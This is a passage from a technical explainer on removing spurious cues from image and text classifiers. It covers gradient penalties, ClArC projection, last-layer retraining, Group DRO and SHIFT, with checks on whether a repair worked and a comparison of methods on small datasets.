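Here θ holds the weights that produce the label and β those that produce the cue. Π keeps only the directions that the training examples cover, and *A* measures how much the test examples vary in the other directions. Removing the cue increases the error exactly when both parts hold. Roughly, the cue and the label must be related in the same way in the uncovered directions as in the covered ones, and the model must not give the cue too much weight. *A* depends on the test examples, so the same removal can help one group and harm another. Khani and Liang also prove that making the cue and the label independent in the data does not determine whether removing the cue helps or harms.

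They then trained networks on 1,000 celebrity photos to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick. The cue was a separate input indicating whether the person wore earrings.

| Group | Share of photos | Accuracy with the cue | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
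| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All photos | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Overall accuracy fell by one percentage point, and accuracy for people wearing both fell by almost 11. But average group accuracy, calculated from the table, rose from 73.3% to 77.6%, and worst-group accuracy rose from 33.3% to 59.1%. Whether this counts as harm depends on which photos the classifier will be used on and which errors matter most. In a classifier for toxic comments, hiding identity words such as "gay" lowered accuracy on toxic comments containing "gay" by 40 points and raised it on harmless ones by 19.

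Khani and Liang found, using pairs of handwritten digits, that the loss of accuracy shrinks as the training set grows. They also offer a way to avoid most of the loss when labels are scarce. The model that uses the cue labels a large set of unlabelled photos, and a new model without the cue learns from both those labels and the original ones. With 50,000 unlabelled photos, overall accuracy on the lipstick task recovered to 83.2%, while accuracy for people wearing only earrings stayed at 58.7%.

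## Removing the cue by changing the model

A developer can't always fix the training data. Cropping an X-ray can't remove every sign of which hospital took it, and retraining a large network from scratch on edited photos may be too expensive. The developer can instead change how the classifier uses the cue, either by changing the training loss or by editing the trained network. The developer still has to specify what to remove. Depending on the method, this means outlining the cue in photos, collecting examples with and without it, recording each photo's group, or judging which features inside the network to remove.

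### Penalising reliance on a marked region

If heatmaps keep highlighting the tag, the developer can make that reliance costly during training. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a penalty on the input gradient in regions that a person has marked as irrelevant. Their loss is

loss = −Σ *y*(*n*, *k*) log *p*(*n*, *k*) + λ₁ Σ [*A*(*n*, *d*) × ∂/∂*x*(*n*, *d*) Σₖ log *p*(*n*, *k*)]² + λ₂ Σ θᵢ²

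The first term is the usual training error, where *y*(*n*, *k*) is 1 if *k* is the correct class of photo *n* and 0 otherwise, and *p*(*n*, *k*) is the classifier's probability for class *k*. In the second term, *A*(*n*, *d*) is 1 if the developer has marked pixel *d* of photo *n* and 0 otherwise. This term grows when a small change to a marked pixel would change the log-probabilities. The third term is an ordinary penalty on large weights. Photos without marks add nothing to the second term, so the developer doesn't have to mark every photo.

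Marking the tag only in the horse photo that revealed the fault would achieve little. In the constructed bird-and-horse classifier, the quantity in square brackets is 4 × (1 − 2*p*) for the tag, where *p* is the probability of "bird". This is about −3.8 for a tagged bird and about −1 for the tagged horse, so after squaring, each tagged bird adds roughly 15 times as much to the penalty as the horse.

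Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network was right on 99.6% of the training images but only 55% of the test images. The same kind of network reached 96% on digits without squares. When the researchers marked the squares in the training images, a network trained with the penalty matched that accuracy.

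Another experiment measured how many images need to be marked. The researchers made tiny coloured images that a network could classify by either of two rules, and the network always learned the one based on the corner pixels. To make it learn the other rule, they had to mark the corners in about 1,000 images, or 5% of the training set. Fifty marked images were enough if every training batch included some of them.

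The developer must also choose λ₁, the strength of the penalty. Validation accuracy is a poor guide because the validation photos usually contain the same cue. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about equally large. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but with a much stronger penalty the network's predictions were no better than chance.

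A variant of the method works without marks made in advance. The developer trains one network, then trains a second with a penalty on the inputs where the first network's gradients were largest, and repeats. An expert then chooses among the networks. On the digits with grey squares, one repetition restored normal accuracy, but in some cases later networks relied on the squares again.

Marking a region works only if the cue is confined to part of the image. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, brightened some of the hand X-rays from one age group and trained a network to predict age. Its accuracy was 78.8% on normal images and 49.8% when every test image was brightened. The brightness affected every pixel, so the mask had to cover the whole image, including the bones. Training with the gradient penalty left both accuracies unchanged.

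A more basic objection is that a penalty on explanations can't guarantee that the network has stopped using the cue. A network can be insensitive to small changes in the tag and still respond when the tag disappears. Anders and colleagues also point out that a network's heatmaps can change almost arbitrarily while its predictions stay the same.

A newer method uses heatmaps to choose examples for further training. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does It Look There?*, sorted image patches into 32 recurring patterns and tracked how each pattern's importance and the network's confidence changed during training. One pattern in handwritten digits counted as evidence for 7 at some stages and for 2 at others. The researchers altered images containing such patterns and trained the network a little further on them. Afterwards, the network confused the two most easily confused classes on about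 5 fewer digit images and 23 fewer small colour photos. These gains are small, and the images had no planted cue, so it is unclear whether the method would remove one.

### Finding the direction of a cue

A developer can find the cue's concept direction, as in the tests with mannequin heads, instead of outlining the cue. This requires a set of examples with the cue and a set without it. The direction *v* is a unit vector with one number for each activation at the chosen layer.

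Anders and colleagues obtain *v* from a support vector machine, a linear classifier that separates the two sets with the widest possible gap. Dreyer and colleagues prefer a direction based on correlation:

*v* ∝ Σ (*a*(*x*) − *ā*) × (*t* − *t̄*)

Here *a*(*x*) is the list of activations for example *x*, *t* is 1 if the example has the cue and 0 if not, and the bars mark averages over all the examples.

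The two methods can give very different directions, because the direction that best detects a cue may not be the direction in which the cue moves the activations. Suppose one activation equals the tag plus the brightness of the photo, and another equals the brightness alone. A classifier can detect the tag perfectly by subtracting the second from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). Adding a tag to a photo changes only the first activation, so the true direction is (1, 0). *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) attributes the errors of classifier-based directions to unrelated signals like brightness, which it calls distractors.

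Dreyer and colleagues measured the error by adding a known cue to images and comparing *v* with the average change in the activations. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the example above it is 0.71. Across three image collections, correlation-based directions scored above 0.9 and classifier-based ones below 0.6. The difference was not visible in heatmaps, because in these collections both kinds of direction appeared to respond to the right part of the image.

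The accuracy of the direction also depends on the examples used to calculate it. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) planted a green box in computer-generated pictures of birds. A correlation-based direction calculated from existing pictures with and without the box had an average similarity of 0.56 to the true changes. The similarity rose to 0.82 when they used pairs of pictures that differed only in the box.

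Finally, the developer has to choose the layer at which to remove the cue. In tests by Anders and colleagues, a simple cue such as the jigsaw pattern was easiest to remove at the input, while the mannequin heads in photos of stoles needed a much later layer.

### Replacing the cue with a reference value

Once *v* is known, the developer can overwrite the part of the activations that lies along it. Anders and colleagues use the formula

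*h*(*a*) = (*I* − *vv*ᵀ)*a* + *vv*ᵀ*z*

where *a* is the list of activations, *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged, and *z* is a reference point. Multiplying by *vv*ᵀ picks out the part of a list that lies along *v*. The formula removes that part from *a* and puts in the corresponding part of *z*. Everything at right angles to *v* stays the same.

Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) is a family of methods based on this formula. The projective version uses the average of clean examples as *z*. The developer inserts *h* into the trained network as an extra layer, without further training. The augmentative version uses the average of examples with the cue as *z*. It applies *h* to a random share of examples from all classes while training continues, so that the cue stops predicting the label. The layers up to the edited one must stay fixed during this training, or *v* would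 become outdated.

The constructed classifier shows why the choice of *z* matters. If its three features are the activations, the tag's direction is (1, 0, 0), and the formula simply replaces the tag's value with the reference's value:

*s* = −2 + 4 × (tag value of *z*) + 1.5 × feathers − 1.5 × mane

| Photo | Original score | Tag set to 0 | Tag set to 1 | Tag set to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged bird | 3.5 | −0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
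| Untagged bird | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Tagged horse | 0.5 | −3.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Untagged horse | −3.5 | −3.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Labels | 98% correct | all "horse" | all "bird" | all correct |

After any of the three edits, adding or removing a tag doesn't change the score, so all three classifiers would pass an intervention test. But two of them are useless, because the constant of −2 was suited to a score in which half the photos gained 4 points from the tag. Fixing the tag at 0 makes scores 2 points too low on average, and fixing it at 1 makes them 2 points too high.

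In this example, any reference value between 0.125 and 0.875 gives the correct labels. The average of all 1,000 photos, 0.5, is in that range, but the average of the clean photos, 0, is not. Anders and colleagues chose a clean reference because it leaves the scores of clean photos unchanged, and they note that this can put the boundary between the classes in the wrong place. As an alternative, they suggest averaging all the examples of the class that has the cue. For the constructed birds, that average is 0.98, so the model would label every photo "bird". A developer should therefore check the reference on photos from every group.

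Further training also solves the problem. With the tag fixed at 0, the classifier only needs to raise its constant from −2 to 0. Because the tag no longer affects the score, the classifier can learn this from the original collection, even though few of the birds are untagged and few of the horses are tagged.

Anders and colleagues tried the augmentative version on ImageNet by pasting artefacts into photos during further training. The jigsaw pattern had made accuracy collapse before this training. Afterwards, accuracy on test photos that all had the pattern recovered to about 50%, and accuracy on unaltered photos did not visibly fall. The garbage truck watermark had barely affected the original network, so there was little room for improvement.

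The projective version is harder to judge from their ImageNet results. In the test with the mannequin direction, the projection raised the average score of the correct class from 0.48 to 0.87, close to the original 0.91. But they used the same *v* to add the cue and to remove it, so the test would have succeeded even if *v* had described something other than mannequin heads.

### What an inaccurate direction removes

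The projection does no harm if all the useful information lies at right angles to *v*. If *v* points partly towards a useful feature, the projection overwrites that feature too.

Suppose the developer of the constructed classifier calculates *v* by comparing all the tagged photos with all the untagged ones. The average tagged photo has the values 1 for the tag, 0.98 for feathers and 0.02 for a mane. The average untagged photo has 0, 0.02 and 0.98. The difference is (1, 0.96, −0.96), which points towards birds almost as much as towards tags. Projecting along this direction, with the average photo as the reference, changes the score to

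*s* = −0.79 + 1.58 × tag − 0.82 × feathers + 0.82 × mane

Feathers now count as evidence for "horse" and a mane as evidence for "bird". Tagged birds score −0.03, untagged birds −1.61, tagged horses 1.61 and untagged horses 0.03, so the classifier gets all 1,000 labels wrong. Comparing tagged birds with untagged birds would have given exactly (1, 0, 0), since those photos differ only in the tag. But in a real network, the activations would also vary for other reasons, and ten untagged birds would be a small sample.

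Anders and colleagues found a real case of this among the stole photos. Some had rounded corners, and all of those showed the same person wearing the same blue stole, so no set of examples could separate the corners from the stole. When the researchers applied the projection at a late layer, the heatmaps showed less relevance on the stole and more on the corners.

Projecting out several cues can severely reduce accuracy. Bareeva and colleagues planted ten background objects in pictures of one bird class out of ten. One network labelled 93.3% of the clean pictures correctly before they projected out the directions for all ten objects, and 3.6% afterwards, which is worse than guessing. In a network for skin lesions, they projected out three real cues, which were plasters, pen marks and reflections. Accuracy on clean images fell from 83.3% to 61.0%. The direction for reflections also responded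 to pale skin and white patches, which may matter for the diagnosis.

Their remedy is to apply the projection only when a condition is met, for example when the network predicts the class that goes with the cue, or when a separate detector finds the cue in the photo. In a horse classifier that relies on hurdles, the hurdle direction may overlap with the direction for stripes, which the network needs to recognise zebras. If the projection applies only to photos that the network labels "horse", it doesn't remove stripe information from correctly labelled zebra photos. With a condition based on the predicted class, accuracy on clean images returned to 93.3% for the birds and 83.3% for the skin lesions.

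The condition protects only the images that don't meet it, so a photo that meets it can still lose useful features. If the detector misses a cue, the fault remains. A condition also can't correct a bad reference value. In the constructed example, untagged photos have a tag value of 0, so if the tag were set to 0 only in tagged photos, the classifier would still label all 1,000 photos "horse".

### Penalising sensitivity along the direction

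Dreyer and colleagues combine the concept direction with the idea of penalising gradients. Their method, Right Reason ClArC, adds this term to the loss during further training:

*L* = (∇ₐ*f*(*a*(*x*)) · *v*)²

The gradient ∇ₐ*f* measures how the output responds to small changes in each activation, and its dot product with *v* measures the response to a small increase in the cue. For the constructed classifier, the gradient is (4, 1.5, −1.5), so the penalty for the tag is 4² = 16. Training reduces the tag's weight and can adjust the constant at the same time, which avoids the problem with the reference value.

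The developer needs to know which examples contain the cue, but not where it is, so the method suits the brightened hand X-rays. Accuracy on brightened images rose from 49.8% to 77.7%, while accuracy on normal images stayed at 78.8%. The penalty added about 20% to the training time, compared with 73% for the penalty on input gradients, which requires computing gradients all the way back to the pixels.

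The developer can also limit the penalty to one class. The researchers added a timestamp to photos of tench, a kind of fish, but a network may reasonably use similar digits to recognise a digital clock. Both older ClArC versions lowered accuracy on the classes that depended on such features, but the new penalty did not when the researchers applied it only to "tench".

The results still depend on *v*. Accuracy on images with the cue was lower with classifier-based directions than with correlation-based ones. Even with a good direction, the penalty can lower accuracy on clean images, which fell from 75.1% to 71.1% for another type of network trained on the hand X-rays.

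### Retraining the last layer

The methods so far assume that the cue and the useful features are both present in the network. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tests whether the useful features are there, using Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting land birds and waterbirds onto photos of land or water. In 95% of the training photos, the background matched the bird. The trained network's worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the original test photos and 93.7% when the backgrounds were replaced with plain grey. Even a network trained only on matching backgrounds reached 94% on grey, compared with 38.4% on the original test photos. Both networks had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight.

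The last layer of a network sets those weights. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore propose Deep Feature Reweighting, which works as follows:

1. Train the network on all the data in the usual way.
2. Discard its last layer and keep the rest fixed.
3. Assemble a small set of examples in which every group is equally common.
4. Train a new last layer on that set.

The last step is an ordinary logistic regression, which takes minutes even for a large network. The new layer has few training examples relative to its number of features, so the researchers add a penalty that sets many weights to zero. They also repeat the step on ten random balanced subsets and average the results. Examples held out from the original training work better than those used in it.

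For the constructed classifier, training on balanced groups would move both the tag's weight and the constant towards 0.

The table shows the results on four standard tasks. Overall accuracy weights the groups by their share of the training data.

| Task | Cue | Worst-group accuracy before | After | Overall accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land bird or waterbird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
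| Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another | Words such as "never" | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comment or not | Mention of a group, such as Muslims | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Overall accuracy fell in every row, because the cue really does help on the common groups.

The method can't recover a feature that the network never learned or has discarded. Kirichenko and colleagues tested it on the joined digits and photos on which Shah and colleagues had shown extreme simplicity bias. When the digit predicted the label in 99% of the training images, a new last layer could tell cars from trucks almost as well as a network trained on those photos alone, but it could not when the digit predicted the label perfectly. With easier images in place of the cars and trucks, a new last layer did well even when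 the digit was a perfect predictor.

In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) address features that a network computes in earlier layers but drops before the last one. They train the new classifier on a selection of features from all the layers, and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several standard tasks.

The balanced set is the other weak point. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) explains that the retraining needs a small set of data that the spurious cue does not affect. In the constructed collection, this set could contain at most 10 photos from each group, and the developer would need some of those for testing.

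### Training for the worst group

Instead of correcting the last layer afterwards, a developer can train the whole network to do well on its worst group. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

minimise over θ: max over *g* of (average loss on group *g*)

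where θ stands for the network's weights. In practice, training gives more weight to the groups with the highest losses.

The two goals favour different classifiers in the constructed example. The loss for a single photo is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. The table compares the original score with *s* = 1.5 × feathers − 1.5 × mane, which ignores the tag.

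| | Original score | Score without the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on tagged birds and untagged horses | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Loss on untagged birds and tagged horses | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| Average over 1,000 photos | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Loss on the worst group | 0.97 | 0.20 |

Ordinary training prefers the original score, because its average loss is lower. Group DRO prefers the score without the tag.

This preference disappears if the network can memorise the rare photos. Its loss is then close to zero on every group in the training set, so there is no worst group left to improve. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, ran into this problem when training networks to recognise blond hair in photos of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photos showed blond men. They compared normal training settings with two ways of preventing memorisation: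 a thousand times the usual penalty on large weights, and stopping training early.

| Training | Worst group, training photos | Worst group, test photos |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, normal settings | 99.9% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO, normal settings | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 40.4% | 37.8% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 14.2% | 25.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 85.1% | 88.3% |

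With normal settings, Group DRO made no difference on the test photos. Preventing memorisation did not help ordinary training either, because the network then did better on the common groups but worse on the rare one. The two methods worked only in combination. The right way to prevent memorisation depends on the task. For a language network that judged whether sentences contradict each other, the stronger penalty did not help, but stopping training early raised Group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 77.7%.

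Small groups remain harder to learn even then. On the Waterbirds photos, accuracy was 15.4 percentage points lower in test than in training for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also try adding *C* / √*n* to the loss of each group, where *n* is the number of training examples in the group and *C* is a constant that the developer chooses. For the constructed photos, this addition is 7 times as large for a group of 10 as for a group of 490, so training concentrates on the rare groups sooner.

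Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, which takes much more work than labelling a small balanced set. Clustering heatmaps with SpRAy can supply some of these labels, but Delzer and Bender found that it works poorly on complex features and very rare groups. They also warn that a validation set with only a handful of rare examples is unreliable for choosing settings. Those settings include when to stop training, λ₁ and the strength of the weight penalty, all of which can decide whether a repair works.

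### Removing internal features by human judgement

Balancing groups is impossible when the cue matches the label in every example, but a person may still be able to recognise which of the network's internal features are irrelevant. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) introduces a method for this called SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming).

SHIFT relies on sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a learned dictionary. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning. The procedure has four steps:

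1. Find the features that contribute most to the classifier's accuracy on its training data.
2. Inspect each feature and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, train the edited classifier a little further on the same data.

The researchers tested it on short biographies, using a classifier built on Pythia-70M, a language model with about 70 million weights. The classifier had to tell professors from nurses, but in its training data all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label as well as profession did. The test data contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

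Step 1 produced 67 features. For each one, the researchers looked at the passages of ordinary text that activated it most strongly and at which words became more or less likely without it. They judged 55 features irrelevant, including some that promoted words associated with women. This required no further labels.

The table shows how often the classifier's answers matched the person's profession and how often they matched their gender. The answers of a classifier that ignores gender would match the person's gender about 50% of the time.

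| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT, steps 1 to 3 | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

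The fourth row is a check on the human judgements. The researchers used the balanced data to find and remove the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender, and this worked no better than removing the features that people had picked by reading. The fifth row shows that the dictionary was necessary. People could recognise a meaning in almost none of the neurons, and the classifier still depended on gender after the researchers used gender labels to choose which neurons to remove.

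Further training could have undone the repair, because gender still predicted the label perfectly in the training data, but in this experiment worst-group accuracy rose by another 13 percentage points. The constructed classifier would need further training to correct its constant, because setting the tag feature to zero makes it label every photo "horse".

Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a method that works even if nobody knows the cue in advance. Their experiment is weaker evidence for that, because they chose the cue themselves, and the one they chose, gender, is easy to recognise in a list of words. A developer might not recognise a feature that detects a hospital's scanner or an agency's house style. Sixty-seven features are also few enough to read through, but a larger network may have too many.

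The method needs a dictionary for the network being debugged, and training one takes a lot of computing power. The dictionary also captures the activations only approximately. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) recomputed the circuit (the diagram of the features that drive the classifier's answers) for the biographies task with a general dictionary and with a more specialised one. Both versions include error terms, which are parts of the activations that affect the answer but that no dictionary feature represents. A person reading the features will not find a cue that acts through those terms.

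## Checking that the repair worked

A repaired classifier should recognise the animal and no longer use the cue. A clean heatmap is weak evidence of either. As Delzer and Bender point out, some explanations look sensible even when a model relies on a spurious cue, because not every input contains it. A heatmap can also fail to show a cue that is present. Suppose the constructed bird-and-horse classifier adds 4 points to the score whenever the tag's brightness is above 0.5. If the tag's brightness is 1, darkening it slightly does not change the score, so a gradient heatmap shows nothing in the corner. Erasing the tag would still lower the score by 4 points.

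Held-out accuracy is no better a test, because the held-out photos contain the same cue. The table compares the constructed classifier with three possible results of a repair.

| Constructed classifier | Held-out accuracy | Labels that change with the tag | Average group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 98% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Tag's weight halved | 99% | 50% | 75% | 0% |
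| Tag's value fixed at 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Tag ignored, animal recognised 95% of the time | 95% | 0% | 95% | 95% |

Halving the tag's weight raises held-out accuracy, but the classifier still gets every untagged bird wrong. The only successful repair lowers held-out accuracy by 3 percentage points. Setting the tag's value to 0 would remove the tag from every heatmap, but the classifier would label all the photos "horse".

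### The checking procedure

Worst-group accuracy identifies the successful repair in this example, but only because the developer knows the cue and has photos from all four groups. In practice, a developer needs several checks, using data that played no part in the repair:

1. Repeat the intervention tests on photos from every group.
2. Measure average and worst-group accuracy on balanced data.
3. Compare the original and repaired classifiers on data from another source.
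4. Search again for other cues.

The intervention tests should record score changes as well as label changes. Alavi trained networks to tell cats from dogs in photos with eight planted cues. Changing one cue rarely changed the label, because the other seven outweighed it. A search based on label changes found nothing in three of five runs, while a search based on score changes found all eight cues.

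The results of an intervention test can also give an upper limit on the error rate after an edit. A prediction on an edited photo can only be wrong if the original prediction was wrong or the edit changed it. Alavi adds a correction for faulty edits, such as one that damages the animal:

error on edited photos ≤ error on ordinary photos + *c* / (1 − δ)

Here *c* is the share of edits that change the prediction and δ is the largest plausible share of faulty edits. The full formula also adds a margin for the limited number of photos. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of ordinary photos, 3% of the edits change its prediction, and at most 10% of the edits are faulty. The limit is then 5% + 3.3% = 8.3%, before adding that margin. In Alavi's tests on bird photos, the limits were 7.8% to 8.9% and the measured errors were 1.6% to 1.8%. The limit applies only to the kinds of edit the developer tested,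 one at a time, and does not cover groups in which the cue always points to the wrong class.

If balanced data are scarce, the developer can create two extreme test sets by editing existing data. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) did this for chest X-rays, adding a different symbol for each of five labels. One test set had the symbol on every positive image, and the other had it on every negative image. A model that relies heavily on the symbol does very well on the first set and very badly on the second. A repaired model should do about equally well on both sets and on the unmarked images.

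For the third check, the developer should run both classifiers on the same outside data. Differences in labelling or image quality then affect both, so a change in the gap between their accuracies from held-out to outside data is better evidence of whether the repair worked than the repaired classifier's accuracy alone. For example, the cleaned-up newsgroup classifier did worse than the original on held-out posts but better on web pages about religion.

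The fourth check is easy to forget once the known cue is gone. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that the usual evaluations mainly confirm that a model avoids specific known cues, and do not show that it uses meaningful features. A strong cue can also hide a weaker one. In one of Alavi's runs, software that searched a network's mistakes for cues found a watermark only after it had dealt with the background.

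### Five repair methods on nine versions of the data

Delzer and Bender compared five repair methods under conditions close to those of the constructed example. They used the five tasks from the tests of Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which ranged from the brightness of a square to the type of follicle in rat ovaries. For four of the tasks, they made two versions of the data with 1,000 images each:

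- In the symmetric version, the cue matched the label in 98% of the images in both classes. The groups had 490, 10, 10 and 490 images, as in the bird-and-horse collection.
- In the asymmetric version, half the images in one class had the cue and only 2% of those in the other did. Only one group was rare.

Each rare group had 8 images for training and 2 for validation. There were too few follicle images to resample, so the researchers used them as they were, which made nine versions in all. They trained one ResNet-18, a fairly small standard image network, on each version and applied every repair method to that same network.

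Before any repair, the network for the symmetric tissue images from two hospitals had an accuracy of 99.0% on validation data but 55.3% on test data with equal-sized groups. It misclassified only two of the 200 validation images, and those were the only two images in one of the rare groups. Checking group accuracy on the training images would not have revealed the fault, because the network had memorised them and scored 100% in every group.

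The table shows average group accuracy on the test data, with true group labels given to the methods that need them. Bold marks the best result in each row.

| Task and version | Before | Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation | Right Reason ClArC | Projective ClArC | Group DRO | Deep Feature Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | **94.5%** | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
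| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 91.5% | **92.4%** | 85.2% | 77.1% | 73.9% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | **79.6%** | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | **86.6%** | 80.5% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
| Blond hair, symmetric | 72.7% | **79.1%** | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| Blond hair, asymmetric | 76.2% | **87.2%** | 78.6% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Tissue, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | **81.3%** | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
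| Tissue, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | **81.8%** |
| Follicles | 72.5% | **83.9%** | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation performed best in six of the nine cases. Its average gain, calculated from the table, was 19 percentage points, compared with 14 for Right Reason ClArC, 11 for projective ClArC, 7 for Group DRO and 4 for Deep Feature Reweighting. It was the only method that clearly helped in the blond hair case, where the cue was the person's sex.

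No method was best in every test, and none fully repaired every network. On the symmetric smiling faces, the best method had a worst-group accuracy of only 51.2%. On the asymmetric tissue images, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation left average group accuracy unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find out why. The generated images looked plausible to them, but it takes a specialist to judge whether a tissue image is realistic or shows cancer.

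The two measures can also move in opposite directions. On the symmetric smiling faces, Group DRO raised average group accuracy by 5 points while worst-group accuracy fell from 7.3% to 4.8%, so a developer who reported only the average would have called this an improvement.

### How fair the comparison was

Several conditions favoured the winning method. Its teacher was again a network trained on data without the spurious correlation, not a person, and it judged four altered versions of every training and validation image. A human expert would have had to look at about 4,000 images for each of the smaller datasets, and might have made different mistakes.

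Deep Feature Reweighting, by contrast, works best with balanced data that the network has not seen. Delzer and Bender did not give it any such data because they wanted all the methods to start from the same images. In most cases, it retrained the last layer on 32 training images. The network usually classified all of them correctly already, so there was almost no error left to reduce and the layer hardly changed. On the follicle dataset, it had 372 images, of which the network initially classified 81.6% correctly, and it came second among the methods. The low average gain is therefore weak evidence of how the method would do with a few hundred new images.

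Bender also helped devise Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, and both researchers co-wrote *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, the 2025 paper on the method. The figures for the four symmetric versions and the follicles are the same as in that paper, so they are not an independent replication. The comparison with the other methods is still useful, because few studies have tested them with so few rare examples. But it covers only one type of network, two classes at a time and one intended cue per dataset, and it gives the accuracies without error margins. Gaps of one or two points in the table may be due to chance.

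### When SpRAy can't supply the group labels

Four of the five methods need group labels, which developers rarely have. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the experiments with labels from SpRAy, the method that clusters heatmaps. They could not get usable labels for four of the nine versions: both versions of the blond hair data, the symmetric tissue images and the asymmetric smiling faces. (The paper's text names the symmetric smiling faces instead, but its tables contain results for that version and none for the asymmetric one.)

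The labels were nearly perfect for the squares, where the cue was the brightness of the whole background, but much worse for the symmetric smiling faces. SpRAy assigned 30 unsmiling faces to the rare group with a bold watermark, and only 6 belonged there. This is surprising, since SpRAy's first success was with a similar mark in horse photos. However, every face had a watermark and only its boldness varied, which is harder to detect than whether a mark is present.

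Sometimes the clusters reflected other features. Among the tissue images, SpRAy picked out a few with a black bar across part of the picture, which occurred in only one class. Photos of blond and other hair tended to group by background colour. These features may also have been spurious cues, but the researchers had no labels to test them with.

Even the usable labels took a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never matched the true groups, so the researchers plotted the heatmaps in two dimensions and outlined the clusters by hand. They also had to try different network layers. Early layers gave the clearest clusters for the squares and late layers for the other datasets. The researchers knew which cue they were looking for, so a developer who doesn't would probably do worse.

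A repair that relies on poor labels can make a network worse. On the follicles, Right Reason ClArC scored 68.8% with SpRAy's labels, compared with 72.5% before any repair and 79.8% with the true labels. But on the symmetric squares it scored higher with SpRAy's labels than with the true ones (86.8% against 79.6%), even though the two sets were almost identical. Differences this large suggest there was also a problem with how the researchers chose among the repaired networks.

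### Choosing a model with two validation images per group

Developers usually try many settings for a repair, such as different layers to edit, and keep the network with the highest average group accuracy on the validation data. If a rare group has only two validation images, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and classifying one more of them correctly raises the average over four groups by 12.5 points.

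A validation set with only a few images from rare groups can favor a bad repair over a good one. Suppose it has four images from two rare groups, and a badly repaired classifier is right on 30% of the images in each group. That classifier will get all four right with a probability of 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. A well-repaired classifier that is right on 90% of such images will get at least one of the four wrong 34% of the time. If the developer tries 300 bad settings and the results are independent, an average of two or three will get all four right and may beat the good classifier. Trying more settings makes this more likely.

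Delzer and Bender repeatedly saw the effects of this. When they used projective ClArC on the asymmetric blond hair data, an edit after the first layer scored best on the validation images, but an edit after the sixth scored best on the test images. With SpRAy's labels for the symmetric smiling faces, Right Reason ClArC produced a network that would have done about as well as the best one with true labels. But the researchers chose a different network, with an accuracy of 57.0%, because they relied on validation images, some of which had wrong group labels.

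The follicle data had larger groups, but choosing the best network was still difficult. The projective ClArC network with the best validation result scored 76.6% on the test. Another network that differed only in how the researchers calculated the cue's direction scored 81.1%. Group DRO and Deep Feature Reweighting gave steadier results, probably because they have fewer settings to search.

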